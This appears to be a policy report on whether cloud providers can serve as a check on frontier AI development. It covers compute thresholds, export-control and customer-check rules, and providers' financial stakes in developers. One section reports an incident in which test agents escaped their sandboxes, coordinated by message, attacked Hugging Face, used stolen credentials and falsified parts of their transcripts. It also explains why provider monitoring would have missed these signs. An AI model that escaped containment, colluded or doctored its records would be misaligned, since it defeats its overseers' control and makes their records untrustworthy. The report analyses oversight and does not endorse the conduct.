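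Such rules are more likely to miss a smaller developer that copies the leaders' methods. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. The cluster of 10,000 chips could train it in 11 days. This is why backslashN considers Anthropic's figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. If small clusters are enough, many of them will be outside the agreement.

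Thresholds also leave out the computing developers use after training. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best, and *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this sometimes takes as much computing as a small training run. It proposes keeping training thresholds as a first screen and adding rules for inference. A provider could count the chip-hours a customer uses for inference, but a high total might mean either a few very capable agents or a popular chatbot.

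Heim and colleagues recommend recording how fast a customer's cluster computes, as well as its total computation, to catch developers that split a training run between providers or accounts. A cluster that could cross the threshold within weeks deserves attention even if the customer leaves before reaching it. Rahman and Tajdari point out that detecting a divided training run depends on each provider recognising its own share as training.

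Developers have begun to propose measurements that only they can make. Kaplan was responding to a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. A provider can't calculate this without access to the model and the test data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how a developer divides its compute among different uses, and the company plans to let outside evaluators check its figures.

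In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each developer log every job's chip-hours, user, model and purpose, and that auditors check the logs. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a developer tried to cheat. A provider could confirm that the logged hours add up to the hours it billed, but not that a job labelled "monitoring" was really monitoring.

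### Could usage data have revealed the attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer in the cloud.

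OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in experiments that began on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, some of them compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20.

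The published accounts focus on the agents and on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, so we can only infer what a cloud provider could have noticed. The answer depends on which data the provider was watching.

Chip usage would probably not have given the attack away. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the models "spent a substantial amount of inference compute", but a large test of agents is expected to use a lot. The agents exchanging messages were no more than about 6 percent of those launched, although they reasoned for unusually long. A classifier would have correctly labelled the work as inference. The chips running the models and the virtual computers running their commands may also have belonged to different providers, in which case neither would have seen the whole operation.

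Network traffic was a better clue, since many of the sandboxes were not supposed to reach the internet. The agents reached it through an internal service with a legitimate outside connection, which OpenAI used to download software packages. A provider would have seen traffic from a service that normally produced some, and would have had little reason to object unless OpenAI had told it which machines should be offline.

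The clearest sign in a cloud account came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used stolen credentials that day to set up load balancers, which direct incoming internet traffic, in OpenAI's public cloud environment. A provider handles such requests itself and would normally log them, but these would have appeared to come from OpenAI.

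Another compute provider, Modal, may have had a better chance of noticing the activity. On July 9 an agent took control of a customer's application running on Modal's platform, and agents later used the application as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal said its platform was not compromised. The company might have noticed the application suddenly contacting many unfamiliar services, but it could hardly have known that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

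OpenAI had far more information than any provider and still failed to stop the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to the hacking tests but advised that there was no need to stop the tests. Another alert followed on July 5. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several such signs. The records were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run different commands.

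Hugging Face found the intrusion first, by using AI to sort through its own security data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave a detailed account of the attack on July 16 but could not identify the model behind it. A cloud provider would have known who its customer was but seen little sign of an attack. To catch a similar attack, the provider would need security logs as well as usage data, and the developer would have to tell it in advance what the developer's agents were not allowed to do.

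## What does the law require of cloud providers so far?

US law does not require cloud companies to look for dangerous AI projects. The main rule now in force on renting out AI chips dates from November 2026. It requires operators of data centres outside the United States to check whether they are supplying a lot of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials and legislators have tried to go further since 2021, and some attempts would have covered any customer, American or foreign.

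| Measure | Whom it targets | What a compute provider must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) and the 2024 proposal based partly on it | Foreign customers | Verify identities and report some training runs | Order stands, apparently no final rule |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Anyone with a very large cluster | Report its location and power | Revoked in January 2025 |
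| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Anyone able to train a very large model | Identify customers, keep records, be able to shut them down | Vetoed |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Most foreign countries | Accept limits on where it puts chips | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign customers | Nothing until the government writes rules under it | Passed the House, apparently not the Senate |
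| Remote access rule (November 2026) | Companies based in embargoed countries | Check customers' ownership and get a licence above a threshold | In force |

### Checking foreign customers

The first measure, Executive Order 13984, was aimed at foreign hackers rather than AI. They had been renting American servers under false names, launching attacks from them and leaving before investigators could trace them. The order, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service to verify their foreign customers' identities. It also let the department restrict accounts from countries or people with a record of such attacks.

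In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A separate part of the order called for anyone, including Americans, who owned a computing cluster above a set size to tell the government where it was and how powerful it was. The threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision. The cluster reports would have shown the government where large training runs could happen, but not who was renting the machines.

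In January 2024 the Commerce Department combined the 2021 identity checks and the 2023 training reports in one proposal. Each cloud company would have had to write a customer identification programme, certify it to the department every year and make its foreign resellers run one too. Companies would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run of the kind Biden's order described. The department left the technical definition of the models covered for later, so companies could not yet tell which runs they would have to report. They would also have had to question American customers, at least briefly, to find out which customers were foreign.

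The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had directed the department to require the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department could still finish the rule on identity checks. Nearly six years after he signed that order, American cloud companies seem to have no general duty to verify who rents their servers, although sanctions law forbids them to serve anyone on the Treasury's blacklist.

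### California's bill for anyone with enough chips

California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It was mainly about developers, but it also imposed duties on anyone operating a computing cluster above the same 10<sup>20</sup> threshold. Those duties applied when a customer rented enough computing power to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million to train.

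The operator would have had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the cluster for, and assess whether it meant to train a covered model. The operator would also have had to keep those records, along with logs of the internet addresses that connected to the cluster, and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would have needed to be able to promptly shut down any of its machines that the customer was using to train or run models.

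SB 1047's rules for cloud providers were close to the know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim had proposed a year earlier, but they differed in a way that matters for shielding. Under the bill, operators would have kept the records and handed them over only when the attorney general asked, whereas Egan and Heim wanted providers to report suspicious customers on their own initiative. Because the bill covered domestic customers, it would have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic as well as to a laboratory in Shenzhen.

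Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it places no duties on the companies that rent them chips.

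### From selling chips to renting them

Export controls offered another way to regulate data centres. The restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022, did not cover cloud rentals. This was because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

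BIS narrowed the gap between the rules for selling chips and renting them in stages. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiaries, even those outside China. BIS restated this requirement on May 31, 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The requirement depended on who received the chips, so it usually did not apply if a Malaysian company owned them and a Chinese company only rented them. The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the rules keep using the chips they had until further notice, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026).

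The Biden administration had tried to impose much broader controls in its last week, in January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended licence requirements for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

A data-centre operator from the United States or certain allied countries could get a single authorisation to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, instead of applying for repeated licences, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In return, it could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside a list of trusted countries, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. It also had to notify BIS 60 days before building in a country it had not previously named.

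Under these conditions, the government would have learned a great deal about where the world's AI chips were, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That month BIS warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer from China or another embargoed country was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, a purpose few customers would disclose.

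In January 2026, US export law began requiring know-your-customer checks from some buyers of advanced chips in China, which the US government does not generally require of American cloud companies such as Amazon or Microsoft. BIS now considers sales of these chips case by case. One condition, according to the rule in the Federal Register, is that the Chinese recipient has "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips over a network. It is unclear how BIS would verify these procedures inside China.

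Congress has considered changing the law behind the 2009 advice. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control access to chips over a network, as well as their shipment. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The Senate had apparently not acted by November, when BIS went ahead with its own rule. Lawmakers were then pushing to add several other export controls to the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

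### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its remote access rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting on it, and BIS issued it without the usual notice (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to a BIS press release (2026).

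The central requirement is set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone who exports advanced US-controlled chips to a data centre, or moves them there from another foreign country, needs a licence if they know that the data centre supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from Macau or from a group of embargoed countries that includes China. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

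A data centre can also need a licence for chips it already has. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 2,000 H100s to a local bank. The bank leaves, and a developer with a parent company in Beijing offers to rent them all. Export law treats that change of use as a transfer, so the operator has to get a licence before it accepts, even if it never dealt with the original American exporter.

An operator cannot avoid liability under export law by not asking who its customer is. The law's definition of "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, and the government can infer that awareness when a company deliberately ignores the facts. BIS also expects data centres to investigate whether people in the embargoed countries own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. An operator is therefore legally safer if it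 looks into its customers, whereas online services in the 1990s had a legal reason not to look at what their customers did.

BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. An operator that applies must tell the government about its customer and wait for permission. The rule therefore gives operators part of the reporting role, although it does not create a general system for reporting training runs.

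Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19, until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", a threat that would worry any operator that hopes to buy more American chips. The legal basis for the threat is less clear, because an operator that continues an existing service isn't moving a chip or changing its use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the government's claims about earlier arrangements of this kind "contestable".

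Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose products and posts to show people, are exempt because BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. This exemption may be the hardest part for an operator to apply, because a social media company could rent chips to rank videos and then use some of them to train a language model. The operator would need to tell those jobs apart using little more than the customer's word and the usage data.

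A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will rent them, because BIS thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips from those countries. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from this part as long as monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster explain that the exporter, or whoever else transfers the chips, files these reports. They are a condition of shipping chips without a licence and are separate from a cloud company's report that a customer has begun a large training run.

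The rule's biggest omission is data centres in the United States. A change of use counts as a transfer only in a foreign country, so the rule does not seem to stop the operator of a data centre in Texas from renting chips to the same Beijing-owned developer. The 2024 proposal would at least have required that operator to identify the customer. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence.

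### How many chips does the threshold allow?

The licence requirement applies when a data centre gives these customers access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so:

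TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, but each number is twice as long, so the TPP is the same. This avoids having to choose among a chip's several peak speeds. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach the threshold.

That is very few chips by the standards of frontier AI. Lambda's site in Texas would hold more than 130 times as many, and 760 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But 760 H100s are enough to train a useful model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP. On 760 chips, that would take about five months.

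This threshold measures the computing power available at one time, as Biden's threshold for clusters did, whereas the EU's AI Act counts the operations used to train a model. An operator can work out from the contract how much computing power a customer will have before the customer runs anything, without estimating utilisation. But the threshold doesn't distinguish between uses, so a Chinese bank running a large customer-service chatbot could cross it as easily as a company training a model to find software vulnerabilities.

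Customers may try to stay below the threshold by dividing their work. BIS adds together the computing power in "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a single system. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would add them together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies would have 7,000 chips, and perhaps none of the ten companies would need a licence. Training one large model across ten such sites would be slow and awkward, but running a finished model on them would be much easier.

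### Early effects in South-East Asia

Shares in two Malaysian companies that investors associate with data centres, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell in response to the new rule before anyone had applied for a licence under it. Each was down more than 19 percent at its lowest point during trading on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

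Malaysia has a lot at stake. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant there said money had not left the market but that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. An anonymous source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the future capacity operators had signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". This is one person's guess, and data centres with a wider range of customers may lose much less.

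Malaysia's trade minister said data centres should comply with the new US restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 24 the United States also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, along with six related companies. Within days, Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host those companies, lease them space or provide them with services, Mustaffa writes.

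Singapore answered more defensively, saying it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Two of its ministries said they were discussing the rule's scope with US officials and looking for ways to keep trusted access to chips for Singaporean companies (EconoTimes).

Both governments had reason to be careful, because BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerated evasion and might respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. Days before BIS announced its rule, Malaysia's government said it was considering its own law to oversee data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to Park (2026), writing in Korean for iNews24.

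### Whose law reaches a data centre?

A data centre can be subject to the law of the country where it stands, the law of its owner's home country and the export rules on its chips. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) use much the same three layers in *AI Compute Sovereignty* to examine which countries control the AI computing power in public clouds. They found specialised AI cloud facilities in only a little over 30 countries. American companies ran about two-thirds of these facilities, and Chinese companies ran most of the rest.

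Most governments therefore have no large AI cloud on their own territory to regulate. Many that do host a foreign company, whose home government may give it conflicting orders. Counting facilities also understates American control, because they differ enormously in size. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States held about 75 percent of the computing power in its worldwide list of large AI clusters, and China about 15 percent. The list covered only a fraction of the world's clusters and probably missed many Chinese ones.

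The United States could use ordinary domestic law, without export controls, to regulate dangerous AI development by anyone on most of this computing power. Export controls matter for the rest. For example, the November rule covers a Singaporean-owned data centre in Malaysia if it uses Nvidia chips. The United States would have much less leverage over the same data centre if its owner were Chinese and its chips were Huawei's. Strict rules on American chips give customers a reason to move to data centres like that, and moving will get easier as Chinese chips improve.

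### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act covers dangerous development by anyone who sells into the European market, but it puts the duties on developers. The Act calls developers "providers", which is easy to misread as cloud providers. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

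A cloud company that only rents out the chips has none of these duties. The Commission has to rely heavily on developers' own figures for how much computing they used. A cloud company's bills would be an obvious check on those figures, but the Act does not require the company to hand them over. NIS2, a separate European cybersecurity law, requires cloud companies to secure their services against attack and report serious incidents, but it does not cover what their customers are building.

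China comes closer to universal identity checks. Its Cybersecurity Law requires users to give their real names for many online services, and Chinese cloud companies normally verify customers' identities before renting them a server. The law also requires network operators to help the police and security agencies. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before launch.

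These measures give the Chinese state good information about who uses domestic clouds, but they were not written to find dangerous training runs. China has no public equivalent of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, and a company has to register when it offers a service to the public. A laboratory that trained a powerful model and kept it for internal use might never have to register it.

### Why would Microsoft ask for customer checks?

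In December 2026 Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* called for mandatory customer checks. Microsoft had made a similar proposal in May 2023. *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* suggested that the most capable models should run only in licensed data centres, whose operators would have to meet security and safety standards. It also extended the banks' know-your-customer principle to "KY3C", which meant knowing the cloud, the customer and the content.

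Microsoft was less enthusiastic about the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal and wanted to narrow it, so its support for a law will probably depend on the law's details.

A narrow duty would cost Microsoft little because it already has a large compliance department and knows its biggest customers well. Fast-growing neoclouds with far fewer staff would find the same work harder, and a licence requirement for data centres could keep some of them out of the market. A legal duty on every provider would also mean Microsoft loses less business when it questions customers, who could otherwise switch to a competitor that asks fewer questions.

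The November rule shows how a security measure can favour American companies. A local cloud company in Malaysia now needs a licence to import advanced chips. Microsoft can import them there without one, provided that someone files the monthly reports and the chips will not supply too much computing power to Chinese customers.

But Microsoft could lose from mandatory checks too. It sells to many foreign governments and businesses, which may not like an American company reporting on them to the US government. It would be responsible for mistakes, and could face a fine and a scandal if it missed a warning sign at one of its largest customers. Microsoft also builds its own models, so rivals that rent computing power from it might object to explaining their plans to it. If the law treated a company's own AI work like a customer's, Microsoft would also have to report on itself.

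The proposal can be a good one even though Microsoft has an interest in it. Kraakman's test is whether a gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in, and a duty on every provider would address that problem. But legislators should look closely at the threshold, the cost for smaller companies and the treatment of internal projects, where Microsoft's interests are most likely to differ from the public's.

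### Rules about rivals and rules about danger

Whether a customer needs a licence under the November rule depends on where its owners are. A Chinese university spin-off may need one to train a harmless translation model, while an American company doesn't need one to train a model that can design pathogens. This makes sense if the aim is to keep China from catching up in military AI, but it does little about accidents or misuse in the United States, where most of the computing power used for frontier AI seems to be.

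Rules based on nationality face less political opposition and are easier to apply. The House passed its remote access bill with only 22 votes against, while SB 1047 divided the AI industry and failed. A provider can often tell from documents who owns a customer, but it normally cannot see whether a project is dangerous. Rules that apply regardless of nationality therefore tend to use the amount of computing as a proxy for danger, as SB 1047 did, even though it is becoming less reliable.

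The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be the most sweeping American measure aimed at the dangers of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to *Reason* magazine, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Even if only developers had to obey the pause, data centres would lose much of their most valuable work. But a ban on developers would not by itself require data centres to watch for violations. A law that did would have to say what operators must look for, whom they must tell and when they must cut off a customer.

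In June 2026 the Commerce Department also used export controls, which were meant for foreign rivals, to make an American company, Anthropic, withdraw its two most advanced models. It did this without any new law about dangerous AI.

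## How independent are cloud providers of the developers they host?

Few of the companies that supply compute to frontier developers are independent of them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google own stakes in their largest AI customers and also build AI models of their own. Oracle and the neoclouds mostly do neither, but some of them depend on one or two customers for much of their business.

### How an investment comes back as cloud spending

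In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. A year later its staff described the contracts in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The cloud companies had obtained large equity stakes in the developers and some rights to a share of their revenue. They also had varying rights to be consulted on a developer's decisions or to limit its dealings with competitors. The developers received money and discounted computing power, but had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud.

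A typical deal works like this:

1. The cloud company buys shares in the developer.
2. The developer promises to buy computing power from that company for several years, often for far more than the sum invested.
3. The developer pays its cloud bills, partly with the investor's money, and the cloud company records the payments as revenue.
4. The cloud company reports the spending still to come as backlog, meaning sales that customers have committed to but that it has not yet delivered. A large backlog makes it easier to justify building more data centres.
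5. If the developer's value rises, so does the value of the cloud company's shares.

Microsoft's deal with Anthropic followed this pattern. Microsoft invested $5 billion in November 2025, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). By the following summer, Microsoft had reported a $3.2 billion quarterly gain on its stake, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026).

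Anthropic does get real computing power for its money, but Microsoft benefits from Anthropic's growth both as a supplier and as a shareholder. This is a problem for anyone who wants Microsoft to act as a check, because a safety report that slowed Anthropic down could reduce both Microsoft's sales and the value of its stake.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is the best documented of these, because accounting rules treat OpenAI as a related party and Microsoft has to disclose what it earns from the company. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised itself as a public benefit corporation. Microsoft held a 27 percent stake after the reorganisation, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code*. By June 2026 its stake had fallen to about 25 percent, partly because OpenAI had raised money from other investors.

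In its annual report, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7 percent of its total revenue. The OpenAI figure, which includes payments under a revenue-sharing agreement, was twice the $11.9 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since the partnership began, so most of the money OpenAI now pays Microsoft must come from OpenAI's users and other investors.

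Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is growing quickly. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, or about 11 percent of its revenue. Xbox, search and advertising, and Windows licences and Surface devices each brought in less. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, covered an analysis of company filings that put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70 percent. Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI, but the executives who run its AI business would have much more to lose, and they would probably have a say in any decision to report OpenAI or cut it off.

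OpenAI matters even more to Microsoft's future sales. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services as part of the 2025 reorganisation, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion commercial backlog. The backlog had reached $677 billion by the end of September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results.

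Microsoft has made long-term commitments of its own to meet this demand. As of June 2026, it had signed leases worth $329.1 billion, mainly for data centres, that had not yet begun. Some last 20 years, while the contracts in its commercial backlog have an average duration of about 2.3 years. The leases serve all of Microsoft's customers, but Microsoft would still owe the rent if its largest customer left.

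Microsoft is also OpenAI's creditor, which gives it another reason not to interrupt OpenAI's business. OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion at the end of September, according to dasTECHNO, about as much as OpenAI generates for Microsoft in 66 days. That is not alarming for a customer of this size, since Microsoft's usual terms allow 30 to 60 days to pay.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Two companies back Anthropic more heavily than Microsoft does. One of them, Amazon, had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Amazon would invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later. Anthropic promised in return to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years.

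Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no voting rights or board seat, according to court filings reported by *The New York Times*. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Google would invest $10 billion more, and a further $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. The next month The Information reported that Anthropic had committed about $200 billion to Google's cloud and chips over five years, more than 40 percent of the backlog that Google's cloud business had disclosed.

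Google therefore had little formal control over Anthropic, at least in 2025, but a large financial stake in it. That is an awkward position for a check, because a shareholder without votes can't order a developer to stop a dangerous project but still loses money if someone else stops it.

Cloud companies also invest in several competing developers. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI expanded its existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years. Having stakes in competing developers makes Amazon less dependent on any one of them. It also gives Amazon an interest in the success of frontier AI as a whole, so Amazon may resist rules that would slow every developer down.

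### Oracle and the neoclouds

Oracle does not build frontier models, so it has no rival product to protect. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years. Oracle announced a total backlog of $455 billion that September. If that figure included the whole contract, OpenAI accounted for about two-thirds of the backlog.

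Neoclouds can be even more dependent. Before going public in 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Microsoft had provided 62 percent of its 2024 revenue.

Developers can also own shares in their cloud providers. When OpenAI signed a contract worth up to $11.9 billion with CoreWeave in March 2025, it received $350 million of CoreWeave's shares, which made OpenAI a part-owner of a company that might have to report on it.

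The table summarizes these ties. Many of the figures come from announcements rather than financial accounts, and some of the investments depend on conditions that the developer may not meet.

| Provider and customer | Investment | Committed spending | Share of the provider's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft owns about 25% (June 2026) | $250 billion, in addition to earlier commitments | 11% of revenue (July–September 2026), 45% of commercial backlog (reported January 2026) |
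| Microsoft and Anthropic | $5 billion | $30 billion | At most about 4% of commercial backlog |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $13 billion, up to $20 billion more | Over $100 billion | Unclear |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Up to $50 billion | $138 billion | Unclear |
| Google and Anthropic | 14% in early 2025, up to $40 billion more since | About $200 billion | Over 40% of cloud backlog (May 2026) |
| Oracle and OpenAI | No direct stake known | About $300 billion | Up to two-thirds of backlog (September 2025) |
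| CoreWeave and Microsoft | No direct stake known | Unclear | 62% of revenue (2024) |
| Lambda and Anthropic | No direct stake known | $35 billion | Unclear, probably very large |

### Who hosts frontier AI?

A provider's ability to act as an independent check depends partly on the customer. Amazon has no financial reason to go easy on a university laboratory that rents a few hundred chips, because it is an outside provider with many customers and losing that one would hardly affect it. For the same reason, it has little incentive to spend much on investigating the laboratory.

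Providers usually learn more about the customers they invest in. The FTC's staff found that some cloud partners received financial data, information about model performance and access to important intellectual property. Microsoft may therefore understand OpenAI's work far better than a provider that sees only chip-hours and electricity bills. But its investment also gives it a reason not to report problems it finds.

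A provider that builds rival models has a different conflict of interest, because it may gain when its customer falls behind. Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft is also moving toward competing with the developers it hosts. Axios reports that it now relies on a mix of its own models and other companies'.

A developer that owns its data centres has no outside host. Google trains Gemini on chips that it designs and runs. Meta is building very large data centres in Ohio and Louisiana, and xAI built its own in Memphis before it merged with SpaceX. An electricity company might notice how much power such a site uses, and a chip supplier knows what it has delivered, but neither can see which jobs are running or stop a particular job. If the law gave such a developer a cloud provider's duties, the developer would be reporting on itself.

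More developers may end up in this position. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on data centres in Texas and New York with the infrastructure company Fluidstack. How much an outside company could observe there will depend on who operates the machines, and a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could operate them itself.

There seems to be no good public estimate of how much frontier compute falls into each of these situations. Lists of data centres usually record the owner, which may not be the company using the chips. Announced contracts include sites not yet built. The situations also overlap, since Google owns its data centres, invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

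Among the largest American developers, Google, Meta and xAI have large data centres of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies that have invested in them, compete with them or expect a large part of their future revenue from them. Judging by these five, neutral hosts with many customers probably supply only a small part of the computing power behind frontier models, although most proposals for cloud oversight seem to be written with such hosts in mind.

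### Too lenient or too harsh

If Microsoft found signs that OpenAI had begun a large training run without telling the regulator, suspending OpenAI for a month would put about $3.3 billion of revenue at risk, at the rate of July to September 2026. Microsoft might recover some of that by renting the chips to another customer, particularly if chips were scarce. The loss on its stake in OpenAI could be larger. If OpenAI were worth $800 billion, a figure used here for illustration, Microsoft's 25 percent would be worth $200 billion. A report to the regulator that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would then cost Microsoft $20 billion on paper, about the same as six months of revenue from OpenAI.

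OpenAI could also retaliate by giving future contracts to Oracle or Amazon. Microsoft used to have the right to match competing offers to supply OpenAI's computing power, but it gave that up in October 2025. Microsoft might still report a violation, but the people deciding whether ambiguous usage data deserved a report would know that reporting it could cost the company a lot of money.

A provider can also be too harsh on a customer that competes with it. Google could in principle delay chip deliveries to Anthropic, demand technical details in the name of safety, or report a harmless training run as suspicious. FTC staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others do not have. A duty to check customers would give these companies an acceptable reason to ask for more of that information.

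Google's investment in Anthropic makes this less likely, because Google would be harming a company that it partly owns and that has promised it about $200 billion. But there is no reason to expect these opposing motives to make Google's decisions fair. Its cloud division might want to protect Anthropic while its AI researchers want to delay it, and an outsider could not tell which group had influenced a decision.

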